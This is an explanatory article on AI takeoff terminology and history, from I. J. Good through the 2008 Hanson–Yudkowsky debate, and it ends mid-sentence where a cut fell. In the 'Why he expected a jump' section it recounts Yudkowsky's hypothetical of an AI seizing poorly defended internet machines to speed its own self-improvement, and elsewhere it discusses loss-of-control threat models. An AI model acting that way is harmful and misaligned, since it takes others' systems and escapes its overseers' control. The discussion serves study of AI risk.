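# FOOM, hard takeoff and intelligence explosion in popular coverage of AI

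## Takeoff speed, arrival dates and the other things these terms describe

An intelligence explosion is hypothetical runaway growth in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI). It would begin when AI systems became good enough at AI research to build better systems, which would then build better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in a 1965 essay. "Hard takeoff" and "fast takeoff" are later names for a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to something far above it. "Foom" is an informal word for much the same thing and comes from a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

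These terms had reached general news by August 2026, when Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that leading figures in AI believed the technology had arrived at "the singularity". The article also raised the possibility that an "intelligence explosion" was beginning. A story like this can include several claims: that a process has started, that it will go quickly, that it will soon reach a given level, and that it will end badly. People do believe some of these claims without believing the others.

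### Levels, a loop and a period

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can, though definitions vary, even within one company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement by the maker of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets a higher standard, requiring AI to do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Axios reported in September 2026 that industry leaders such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, speak of AGI as having arrived. Whether they are right may depend on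 the definition, since a system could plausibly meet one of these years before another.

Superintelligence is the higher level, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Public definitions can be weaker here too. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the signatories of an October 2025 statement warned of systems that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task, a description that also fits systems only slightly better than people.

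Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, divide this loop into two steps. First, AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, which is like hiring a larger and faster research staff. That staff then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again.

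The loop can run without speeding up progress much. Good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, experiments need computing power, and a few tasks that only humans can do may hold up everything else. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. So a company that announces recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense has said that a loop is running, but not how much it speeds up progress.

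An intelligence explosion is an outcome that the loop might produce. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, though they admit in a note that a precise test is "tricky" to write. Other definitions combine the mechanism and the outcome. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and gave them this definition: AI develops more advanced AI, faster and better each time, ability grows exponentially, and past some point the process no longer requires people. The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, but differed widely about when it would happen and how quickly. Journalists who use these terms interchangeably may therefore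 be following researchers' own usage.

Takeoff is the period in which AI advances from one stated level, often human level, to a higher one, often superintelligence. Takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts, regardless of the year it begins. A hard or fast takeoff is short, and a soft or slow takeoff is long or gradual. Foom is roughly a hard takeoff in which one AI system improves itself.

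A self-improvement loop is easy to confuse with a hard takeoff, in which AI ability rises over a short period, because the best-known arguments for a hard takeoff rely on self-improvement. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, explains that either could happen without the other. Ordinary research by humans might produce a leap in ability big enough for a hard takeoff, and a self-improvement loop might run slowly, at least at first.

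"Singularity" is the least settled of these terms. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used it for the point beyond which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. Axios defined it as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution", which puts it at the start of the self-improvement loop, possibly long before anything superhuman exists. Ord uses the mathematical sense, in which a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and he is not sure that anyone in the field thinks real AI will do this. "The singularity has begun", in Axios' sense, could be true whether takeoff lasts six months or thirty years.

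### Five questions that coverage runs together

1. When does takeoff start?
2. How long does it last?
3. Does ability rise smoothly, or in jumps?
4. Does one project drive it, or the whole economy?
5. Is the result harmful?

People in the field call a forecast of a start date a timeline. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes takeoff speed as "related to, but distinct from" timelines, because a timeline gives the date when very powerful AI arrives and takeoff speed describes what happens after that.

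How long takeoff lasts depends a good deal on whether the loop needs new hardware as well as better software. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, bases two scenarios on this difference. In her "fast" scenario, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months through software alone. In her "slow" one, progress is more gradual because the loop starts only once machines also automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. Even then, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable in a matter of years.

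The length of a takeoff also depends on where a forecaster sets its start and end. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Davidson measured from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Comparing two such figures therefore requires checking their endpoints.

Smoothness is a different property from speed. A quantity can double every month and still pass through every value on the way up. In this literature, a discontinuity is a sudden jump above the earlier trend. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gave an example. Suppose that progress comes entirely from steadily larger training runs, that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train,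 and that superintelligence takes 10³⁴. Both milestones may be far off because they require so much computation, but the second requires only a little over three times as much as the first, and the commenter supposed that a single year might separate them. Takeoff would then start late and finish quickly, with smooth progress throughout.

Cotra points out that AI progress may look smooth inside a laboratory but sudden to the public. In her fast scenario, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but without a break, while physical technology would barely change until the new AI began working on it, and then would change all at once. Observers could therefore disagree about whether there had been a jump, depending on whether they were watching the AI or the physical technology.

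Who drives takeoff is also a separate question from how smooth it is. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki and only a rough guide, compares several well-known scenarios feature by feature. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff has a sudden jump and one project far ahead of the rest. The "slow takeoff" of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has neither. In the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios, there is no sudden jump, but a single project can still get massively ahead. The page counts all three as intelligence explosions. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which maps how assumptions about AI lead to different scenarios, also treats jumps, speed and the spread of AI among many systems as three separate outcomes.

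"Fast" does not mean "concentrated", but the two are connected. In a short takeoff, a small lead can become a very large one. Cotra, for example, considers a country whose six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons. The same lead might matter little in a takeoff lasting several decades. This argument from speed to concentration depends on assumptions someone could dispute, such as that rivals cannot copy the work.

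Harm is the question that coverage most readily confuses with the others, though none of the definitions above mentions it. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring forward benefits such as medical cures by years or decades, and discuss the dangers separately: society would have less time to adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and whoever commanded those systems could escape the usual checks on power. Speed matters to each of these dangers, which is why OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff is "easier to make safe", though this doesn't mean it would be safe. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in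 the very near term". That warning is about danger and timing, so a person could issue it and still expect a gradual takeoff.

### Soon or late, slow or fast

The date takeoff starts and the time it takes can vary independently, as two cases with invented dates show. In the first, human-level AI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2048, so takeoff starts soon but is slow, lasting 20 years. In the second, human-level AI arrives in January 2060 and superintelligence in July 2060, so takeoff starts late but is fast, lasting six months. Takeoff could also be soon and fast, or late and slow.

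| Invented dates | Slow takeoff (20 years) | Fast takeoff (six months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | Case A: human-level AI in 2028, superintelligence in 2048 | Case C: human-level AI in January 2028, superintelligence in July 2028 |
| **Late** | Case D: human-level AI in 2060, superintelligence in 2080 | Case B: human-level AI in January 2060, superintelligence in July 2060 |

Cases B and C have equally fast takeoffs, 32 years apart. Someone who predicts only "a fast takeoff" has ruled out A and D but hasn't ruled out any calendar year. The date of superintelligence is the start date plus the length of takeoff, so a forecaster must give two of these three numbers before anyone can work out the third. Superintelligence can also arrive earlier with a slower takeoff. Takeoff in case A lasts forty times as long as in case B, but superintelligence arrives about twelve years earlier.

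Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff (case A). OpenAI used the same grid in a 2023 statement, copied on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. It wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that takeoff from there could be slow or fast. It added that many at the company thought the safest of the four boxes was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

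Their reason was that the two variables influence each other. If AGI came early, there would be less spare computing power for a new kind of AI to take up all at once (a "compute overhang"), so takeoff would be slower. Cotra expects the opposite link, with a person who believes in a slower takeoff probably also having reason to expect a longer wait for fully automated science. According to the LessWrong post about the word "slow", a smooth takeoff might well bring superintelligence sooner, because useful AI would be contributing to AI research throughout. Since these writers disagree about the direction of the link, a reader cannot safely infer an arrival date from a takeoff speed.

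What counts as "soon" also depends on when the prediction was made. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that a prediction of superintelligence before 2029 would have counted as a long timeline in 2000. A looser definition of AGI can also lengthen takeoff without changing any event. If the press in case B had already called some milder system AGI in 2050, takeoff would last ten years instead of six months, though every machine would appear on the same day as before. Cotra thinks something like this is happening, because people with the very shortest timelines tend to be forecasting a milder AGI, which makes them sound as if they expect a longer takeoff than they do.

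The author of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* spent a long time hearing "slow takeoff" as a statement about the calendar, and expected policymakers to hear it that way too. This is one of two misreadings that the vocabulary makes possible:

- A reader takes a claim about how fast AI would improve as a claim about when human-level AI will arrive.
- A reader takes "fast takeoff" to mean that superintelligence appears overnight.

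## 1965 to 2007, from intelligence explosion to hard takeoff

Early writers on self-improving machines often predicted in the same passage when the machines would arrive and how fast change would follow. Several of the predicted dates have passed without such machines arriving. The predictions about speed are harder to check because they concern what would happen after the machines arrived.

### Good's explosion and Good's dates

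Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the essay is about something else. Good wrote at length about meaning, memory and "cell assemblies" (groups of brain cells that work together), because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on artificial neural circuitry. The few sentences that made the essay famous, which Vinge (1993) quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, contain an argument in five steps:

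1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines that are better still.
4. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

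A writer at Gizmodo later called this "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps are coherent. If people managed to build a machine cleverer than themselves, that machine would be a better designer and ought to manage the next one. Step four, where Good says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, needs more support. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor gains 10 points, the next gains 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, but none reaches 120. Good's conclusion also depends on how long each redesign takes. If a machine needed a decade to produce its successor, progress would be very slow.

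Good had written more about speed three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, a "baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. In a footnote, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he expected problems such as those in medicine to make "giant strides every month". That would be extraordinary progress, but much slower than a takeoff in a single night. He also allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

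In the 1962 essay, the explosion starts from a machine roughly as capable as a human genius, while in the 1965 essay it starts from one that already far surpasses everybody, which by later definitions is a superintelligence. So the explosion in Good's best-known passage, from 1965, begins about where a takeoff in the usual modern sense ends. The passage can't be used to estimate how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence, although people who quote it in arguments about takeoff often seem to want to use it that way.

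Good's dates changed while his argument stayed much the same. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the rest of that sentence, quoted in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he added that the machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion", but the date he gave was for the first machine. The century ended without one. This counts against Good's judgement of timelines but is very little evidence about step four, which nobody has had the chance to test.

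Descriptions of what would happen once thinking machines existed predate 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that a machine thinking method, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described the explosion itself, writing that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a good enough machine was put to work designing a better one.

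### A magazine forecast in 1970

Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, told readers of Life magazine a similar story. Shaky was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform, climb it and shove a block off the top. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself with "fantastic speed", becoming a genius within a few months and reaching "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

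That is a timeline of 1973 to 1978 and a takeoff of perhaps a year. Darrach then checked with other people in the field. Many of them thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years". Darrach reported objections to the date but none to the speed of the takeoff, so a reader could easily have concluded that the experts accepted the speed and disagreed only about the date.

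In this quotation, Minsky's machine improves by learning rather than by designing successors, as Good's does. Darrach also wrote that researchers at Minsky's laboratory foresaw a computer that could build one far more intelligent than itself, "and so on indefinitely", and that Minsky worried that "the spiral could get out of control".

The quotation may be inaccurate, because Minsky reportedly disputed it afterwards and Darrach was an excitable witness. He got gooseflesh when he decided that Shaky was thinking the same thing as he was, and he gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Whatever Minsky told him, Life's readers saw this version, which gave both a date and a speed without using the words "singularity" or "takeoff".

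### Vinge's thirty years and his "day or two"

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. A slightly different version appeared in the magazine Whole Earth Review that winter. The essay's abstract opens with the prediction that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after" the human era would end.

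Vinge gave an unusually exact timeline for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He committed himself to a range because the science writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But he thought the Singularity might never come if individual brain cells do far more computing than people generally believed, as a minority of participants suspected at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines. Most participants had put hardware as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away. If the minority were right, computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and Vinge thought hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

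He was much less exact about speed. He wrote that the change would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far" and would throw away the old rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye". In the next sentence, though, he gave a much longer timescale, writing that developments once thought a million years off would likely happen "in the next century". Later he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrived, and said he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

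The boldest-sounding forecast in Vinge's 1993 essay, change within hours, comes from Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 science fiction story in which the new intelligence comes from engineered cells, not a computer. Vinge credits the story in a parenthesis and does not adopt the image as his own prediction. People who remember him as forecasting an overnight transformation are still partly right, because "a day or two" and "the blink of an eye" are his own words. But he hedges with "perhaps" and "probably" and offers a choice between days and months, which is easy to lose in a summary.

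Vinge expected the approach to be visible for years, as automation took over increasingly high-level work and radical ideas spread faster. The triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible for it, whom he imagined protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Observers could easily mistake the gradual approach for evidence that no abrupt event would follow.

Vinge took "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann, whom a colleague had described as talking of ever faster progress towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress, but wrote that for him, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". The word therefore had at least two senses before any newspaper used it, one about acceleration and the other about minds that people cannot predict.

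Neither sense quite matches Good's. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one of them was an intelligent computer. The others were large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than AI, and a singularity reached that way might begin without any machine redesigning itself. Still, Vinge praised Good for capturing "the essence of the runaway", and Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat "singularity" as simply a later name for Good's intelligence explosion.

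### Kurzweil's curve

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the singularity at about 2045. An archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, outlines his reasoning. Moore's law, the regular increase in the power of integrated circuits, continued an exponential trend that Kurzweil traced back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical computers. He expected the trend to continue through further changes of technology, so that in a few decades the computing power of all computers would exceed that of human brains, and superhuman AI would appear around the same time.

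A forecast of this sort gives both the date when machines match people and the speed of progress afterward. Suppose machines have a millionth of the computing power they need to match people, and their power doubles every year. Twenty doublings multiply power by about a million, so machines match people in about 20 years and become roughly a thousand times more powerful in the ten years after that. If power doubles only every two years, the first stage takes 40 years and the second takes 20. As long as the doubling time is constant, assuming a longer one delays the arrival date and also slows the progress that follows.

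In both Good's and Vinge's arguments, machines eventually do the research themselves, so the doubling time need not stay what it was when people did it. A reader who takes the 2045 date for the "singularity" from Kurzweil's book and applies it to Good's intelligence explosion is combining two different arguments.

A plain exponential curve also has no point at which it suddenly takes off, because it rises by the same percentage every year. A year such as 2045 is when the curve crosses a threshold that somebody has chosen, and it can look like a sharp bend on a graph only because of the scale of the axes. Kurzweil's other well-known date is 2029, when he expects machines to match human intelligence. That is 16 years before his singularity, so his own dates don't describe an overnight change.

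*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) combines Vinge's 1993 text with later comments. In one, he affirms that "now in 2003" he still finds his range of dates reasonable. In another, he worries that people may never learn to organise software well enough to use the hardware. He considered this the strongest argument against any singularity, and it also applies to Kurzweil's trend. He proposed a half-joking law under which the best possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware power doubled every year, its logarithm would rise by the same amount each year, so what computers can do would grow at most linearly and there would be no runaway.

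The date survived popular retelling better than the speed did. In the archived encyclopedia article, Kurzweil's "around 2045" stands next to "some time before 2030" for Vinge, without the early end of Vinge's range. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, a digest of a press article that may date from slightly after 2007, has Vinge predicting that computers would be so powerful "by 2030" that a new form of superintelligence would emerge. His point at which prediction fails is there as well, as the edge of a black hole, beyond which the new civilisation would be as unknowable to people as theirs is to a goldfish. (The 1993 essay has "an opaque wall across the future" and no black hole, though Vinge may have used that image elsewhere.)

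The digest gave readers a year and presented "singularity" as a limit on prediction, but did not indicate whether the change would take a weekend or half a century. In 1970, Life had given its readers the speed in months without using the word. Two pieces are too few to establish how the press in general understood the idea. They do show that a journalist could report "singularity" quite faithfully, in Vinge's own main sense, and still leave readers to supply the speed themselves.

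### "Hard takeoff" before 2008

The terms for speed came from a smaller group of enthusiasts who talked largely on mailing lists. In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list (1998), a forum for people who hoped technology would carry humans beyond their present limits, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's singularity. One contributor, Hal Finney, asked whether people could understand posthumans at all, or would be like insects trying to understand human society. This was again the question of unpredictability, which people can discuss without considering how long the transition would last.

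Eliezer Yudkowsky was more interested in pace. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length work on designing AI that would benefit people, he wrote that AIs might improve enormously past the human level, "and very quickly by the standards of human timescales". His reasons included self-improvement, the ability to add hardware, and the faster clock speed of transistors compared with brain cells. Only the first is Good's loop. Yudkowsky called the outcome possible, gave no year for it in that passage, and used it as a condition that a safe design would have to meet, so his remark is best read as a design requirement rather than a forecast.

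Vinge defined both terms in later comments. In a "hard takeoff", he wrote, the transition to superhuman control takes "just a few hundred hours", and he again gave "Blood Music" as the example. A "soft takeoff" takes "decades, perhaps more than a century". In 1993 he had used Bear's story to illustrate change in "a matter of hours", but now it illustrated a period of about two weeks. Vinge had turned the short period from a fictional illustration into a definition, though he still did not claim that a hard takeoff was more likely than a soft one.

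He drew the distinction to help with planning. He thought a hard takeoff would be very hard to prepare for, while a soft one would allow for experimentation. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two countries running rival secret projects and surrendering all human judgement in the last few hours. His range of dates applied to both kinds of takeoff.

It is unclear who coined the terms. The comment that defines them is undated but probably belongs with the one from 2003. Vinge put both terms in quotation marks before explaining them, as a writer might do with either new or borrowed words, and he didn't claim to have coined them. His text shows at most that the pair existed by about 2003, and Yudkowsky or others on the mailing lists may well have used it earlier. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists further pieces by Vinge, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher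 Ben Goertzel with "hard takeoff" or "hard take off" in their titles, but the list doesn't establish who was first.

Vinge's definitions leave a wide gap between hard and soft takeoff. Takeoffs of six months or five years are far too long to be hard and far too short to be soft, and the 16 years between Kurzweil's two dates do not quite fit either definition. Nick Bostrom added a middle category in 2014, but until then a writer who expected a takeoff of a year or two had to stretch one of the existing terms. "Hard" was the natural choice, but it implied Vinge's two weeks. His definition also measures the time until superhuman *control*, whereas later ones usually measure the time until AI reaches some level of ability. The two could differ by years if very capable machines worked under human direction for a long time, or if people handed control to machines before they were especially capable.

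## 2008, the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the word foom

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and some of the comments, along with an earlier exchange from June 2008 and guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

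Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system could get far ahead of everybody else. Both thought change could be fast. Hanson believed that the world economy might one day double in size every month, or even every week.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", a post about an imaginary company. People use some tools to improve others, and occasionally a set of tools is so good for improving one another that progress comes in a burst. Hanson thought such bursts usually ran out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that could produce another. It plans to keep its best tools to itself and use each generation to design the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most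 industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The next day Hanson offered a real case, that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who had proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen what was coming long before most people, and his team was skilled, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why the same problem wouldn't hold back a small team of AI minds.

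Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little of the work. If a team makes only 1 percent of the technical progress it relies on and gets the rest from outside, a 50 percent improvement in its productivity adds just 0.5 percent to the total. For an AI that could do nearly all the work itself, the same improvement would add nearly 50 percent. Much of the later argument depends on whether any project could become that self-sufficient.

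### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

Yudkowsky starts his case by distinguishing the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but a better cat does not make natural selection work any better. Rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, changed how selection itself operates. Likewise, each discovery in science and technology makes others easier, so knowledge can grow faster and faster, but people make these discoveries with brains that have hardly changed since the first farmers.

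An AI might be able to change the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky imagined asking a very capable AI to design a better way of storing and retrieving memories. The AI could approach this as it would any other programming problem. But if its own memory used the old method, it could install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better mind. He reserved "recursive self-improvement" for an AI rewriting itself in this way and objected to people who applied the term to humans inventing agriculture. (Ord's later usage is much broader.)

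He illustrated the difference with a bond. Suppose that a $100 bond pays 10 percent a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $300 of it after 30 years. An owner who reinvests it in more bonds on the same terms holds about $1,745 by then, because the interest has been earning interest. In Yudkowsky's notation, the spender's total follows

y = m · t,

where t is time and m is a constant, while the reinvestor's wealth follows

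dy/dt = m · y,

which means that it grows in proportion to how much there already is. The result is exponential growth.

Yudkowsky accepted that ordinary technology, which already benefits from reinvestment, had progressed roughly exponentially, but he argued that AI would add another feedback loop. If computers improve exponentially while humans do the research, he thought it would be very odd for the curve to keep the same shape once the improving computers were doing it. He did not believe that anyone could solve equations for this feedback to get a realistic description of a self-improving AI. The equations supported the loose conclusion that progress ought to speed up, but not an estimate of how much.

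### Why he expected a jump

A feedback loop can also peter out. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster, but later gains would shrink so quickly that the total never exceeded 25 percent. He thought something similar had happened to EURISKO, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb, including those for modifying rules of thumb, but it still eventually stopped improving.

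The opposite case was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. At a *k* of 0.9994, a thousand neutrons would lead to fewer than two million in total before the reaction died out. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. By analogy, an AI might improve itself only slightly for years until, after one more modest advance, each improvement led to more than one further improvement.

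Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve very rapidly. A soft takeoff would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

Yudkowsky's keyhole, the range of growth curves that neither stall nor explode, seems wider than he suggested. Suppose an AI's rate of improvement rises with the square root of its ability, and its ability starts at 1. It reaches 36 after ten units of time and 121 after twenty. This AI never stalls or explodes, and its percentage growth keeps slowing. Many other curves behave similarly. Yudkowsky's argument about the length of those units is better. He was imagining minds that might run a million times faster than human engineers, and if a unit were an hour, even this curve would look like a sudden jump to people watching it. It would be a coincidence if such a machine improved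 at a pace that humans found comfortable.

Another objection is that each improvement might be much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of human size, and that the later steps in their evolution didn't take vastly longer than the earlier ones. He saw little reason to expect an intelligent designer to hit a barrier when evolution, a blind process, had reached human intelligence without hitting one. This is some evidence about progress up to the human level but much weaker evidence about progress beyond it. Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning analogical, and he allowed that a designer with insight might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not.

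Several of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a jump didn't depend on an AI redesigning itself. One discovery can lead to a cascade of others, as farming led to cities and writing. A single insight, such as calculus, can make many problems easier. And an AI might suddenly acquire more computers. "Hard Takeoff", published on 2 December, describes an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended machines across the internet. With 600,000 processors, it would finish in a month if the work divided evenly. Real work rarely divides that neatly, but the example shows how a project could speed up abruptly without first becoming any cleverer.

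In "Recursive Self-Improvement", the 1 December post that "Hard Takeoff" continues, Yudkowsky wrote that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected that by the end of that period the AI would be far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

In Yudkowsky's account, those weeks or hours begin only once an AI can make improvements large enough to lead to others. Human programmers have to push the system to that point, and he did not say how long that would take. He wrote "weeks" as well as "hours", and he was describing only the last stretch of a development that might already have lasted decades, so his words only partly support the reading that superintelligence would appear overnight.

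### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his expectations on economic history. He thought that growth had been fairly steady for very long periods, with rare and rather sudden shifts to a much faster rate. He called each period a growth mode. An earlier paper of his, to which Yudkowsky linked during the debate, fitted exponential curves to estimates of world output and found roughly these doubling times:

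| Growth mode | Rough start | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The industrial figure is the rate the fitted curve settles into once industry has fully taken over from farming. The actual world economy has grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 years.

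Hanson asked what would happen after another shift of similar size. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 246 gives a little over nine days, and dividing it by 144 gives sixteen. Starting from 15 years instead gives about 22 and 38 days. In the debate he gave the new doubling time as "a week to a month" and expected the transition to take a few years at most.

An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year. Hanson expected that within a few years this might hit physical limits or give way to an even faster mode of growth. Monthly doubling is an explosion by any ordinary standard, and readers who know Hanson only as the sceptic in the debate would probably be surprised that he proposed it.

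Hanson was extrapolating from only two speed-ups among humans, or three counting the much earlier shift from animal brains to humans, and the dates and sizes of the ancient ones are uncertain. He knew this evidence was thin, and put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky objected more to the method than to the number of cases. Human brains had produced all the recent growth, so he saw no reason for the old pattern to survive a change in the brains. He also asked why anyone should expect the same monthly doubling whether the next big invention was a superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He thought a month was much too slow for the superintelligence and much too fast for the drugs. Hanson answered that he was estimating across all the possibilities and had never claimed that each would produce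 the same rate. That is a fair defence, but it leaves his figure less useful to someone interested in AI in particular.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the largest accelerations should have come with advances such as culture, writing and science. But the shifts to humans, farming and industry seemed to him similar in size, and he doubted that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't meant his theory to make such direct predictions, because population and the amount of grain are poor measures of how well anyone is thinking. Hanson then wondered how Yudkowsky could be so confident in ideas he couldn't connect to the historical record. Hanson seems to have had the better of this exchange, but it shows at most that the theory was poorly tested.

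### One machine or many firms

On 16 November Hanson listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead of its rivals. The lead is larger if a few crucial choices decide the outcome or if early success makes later success easier, and smaller if the winner depends on suppliers, shares standards with competitors or lets information leak. He thought humans left chimpanzees far behind largely because chimpanzees couldn't copy human innovations, while farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn from them.

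Hanson worked this out for the kind of machine intelligence he understood best, a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leading project would probably be no more than about a year ahead. It would then need many small improvements to make its emulations cheap, and time to win over regulators and customers. Its owners might make trillions of dollars, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson did not see how they could take over.

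Shulman thought that emulations could produce a hard takeoff too. In his model, a project's pace of research is

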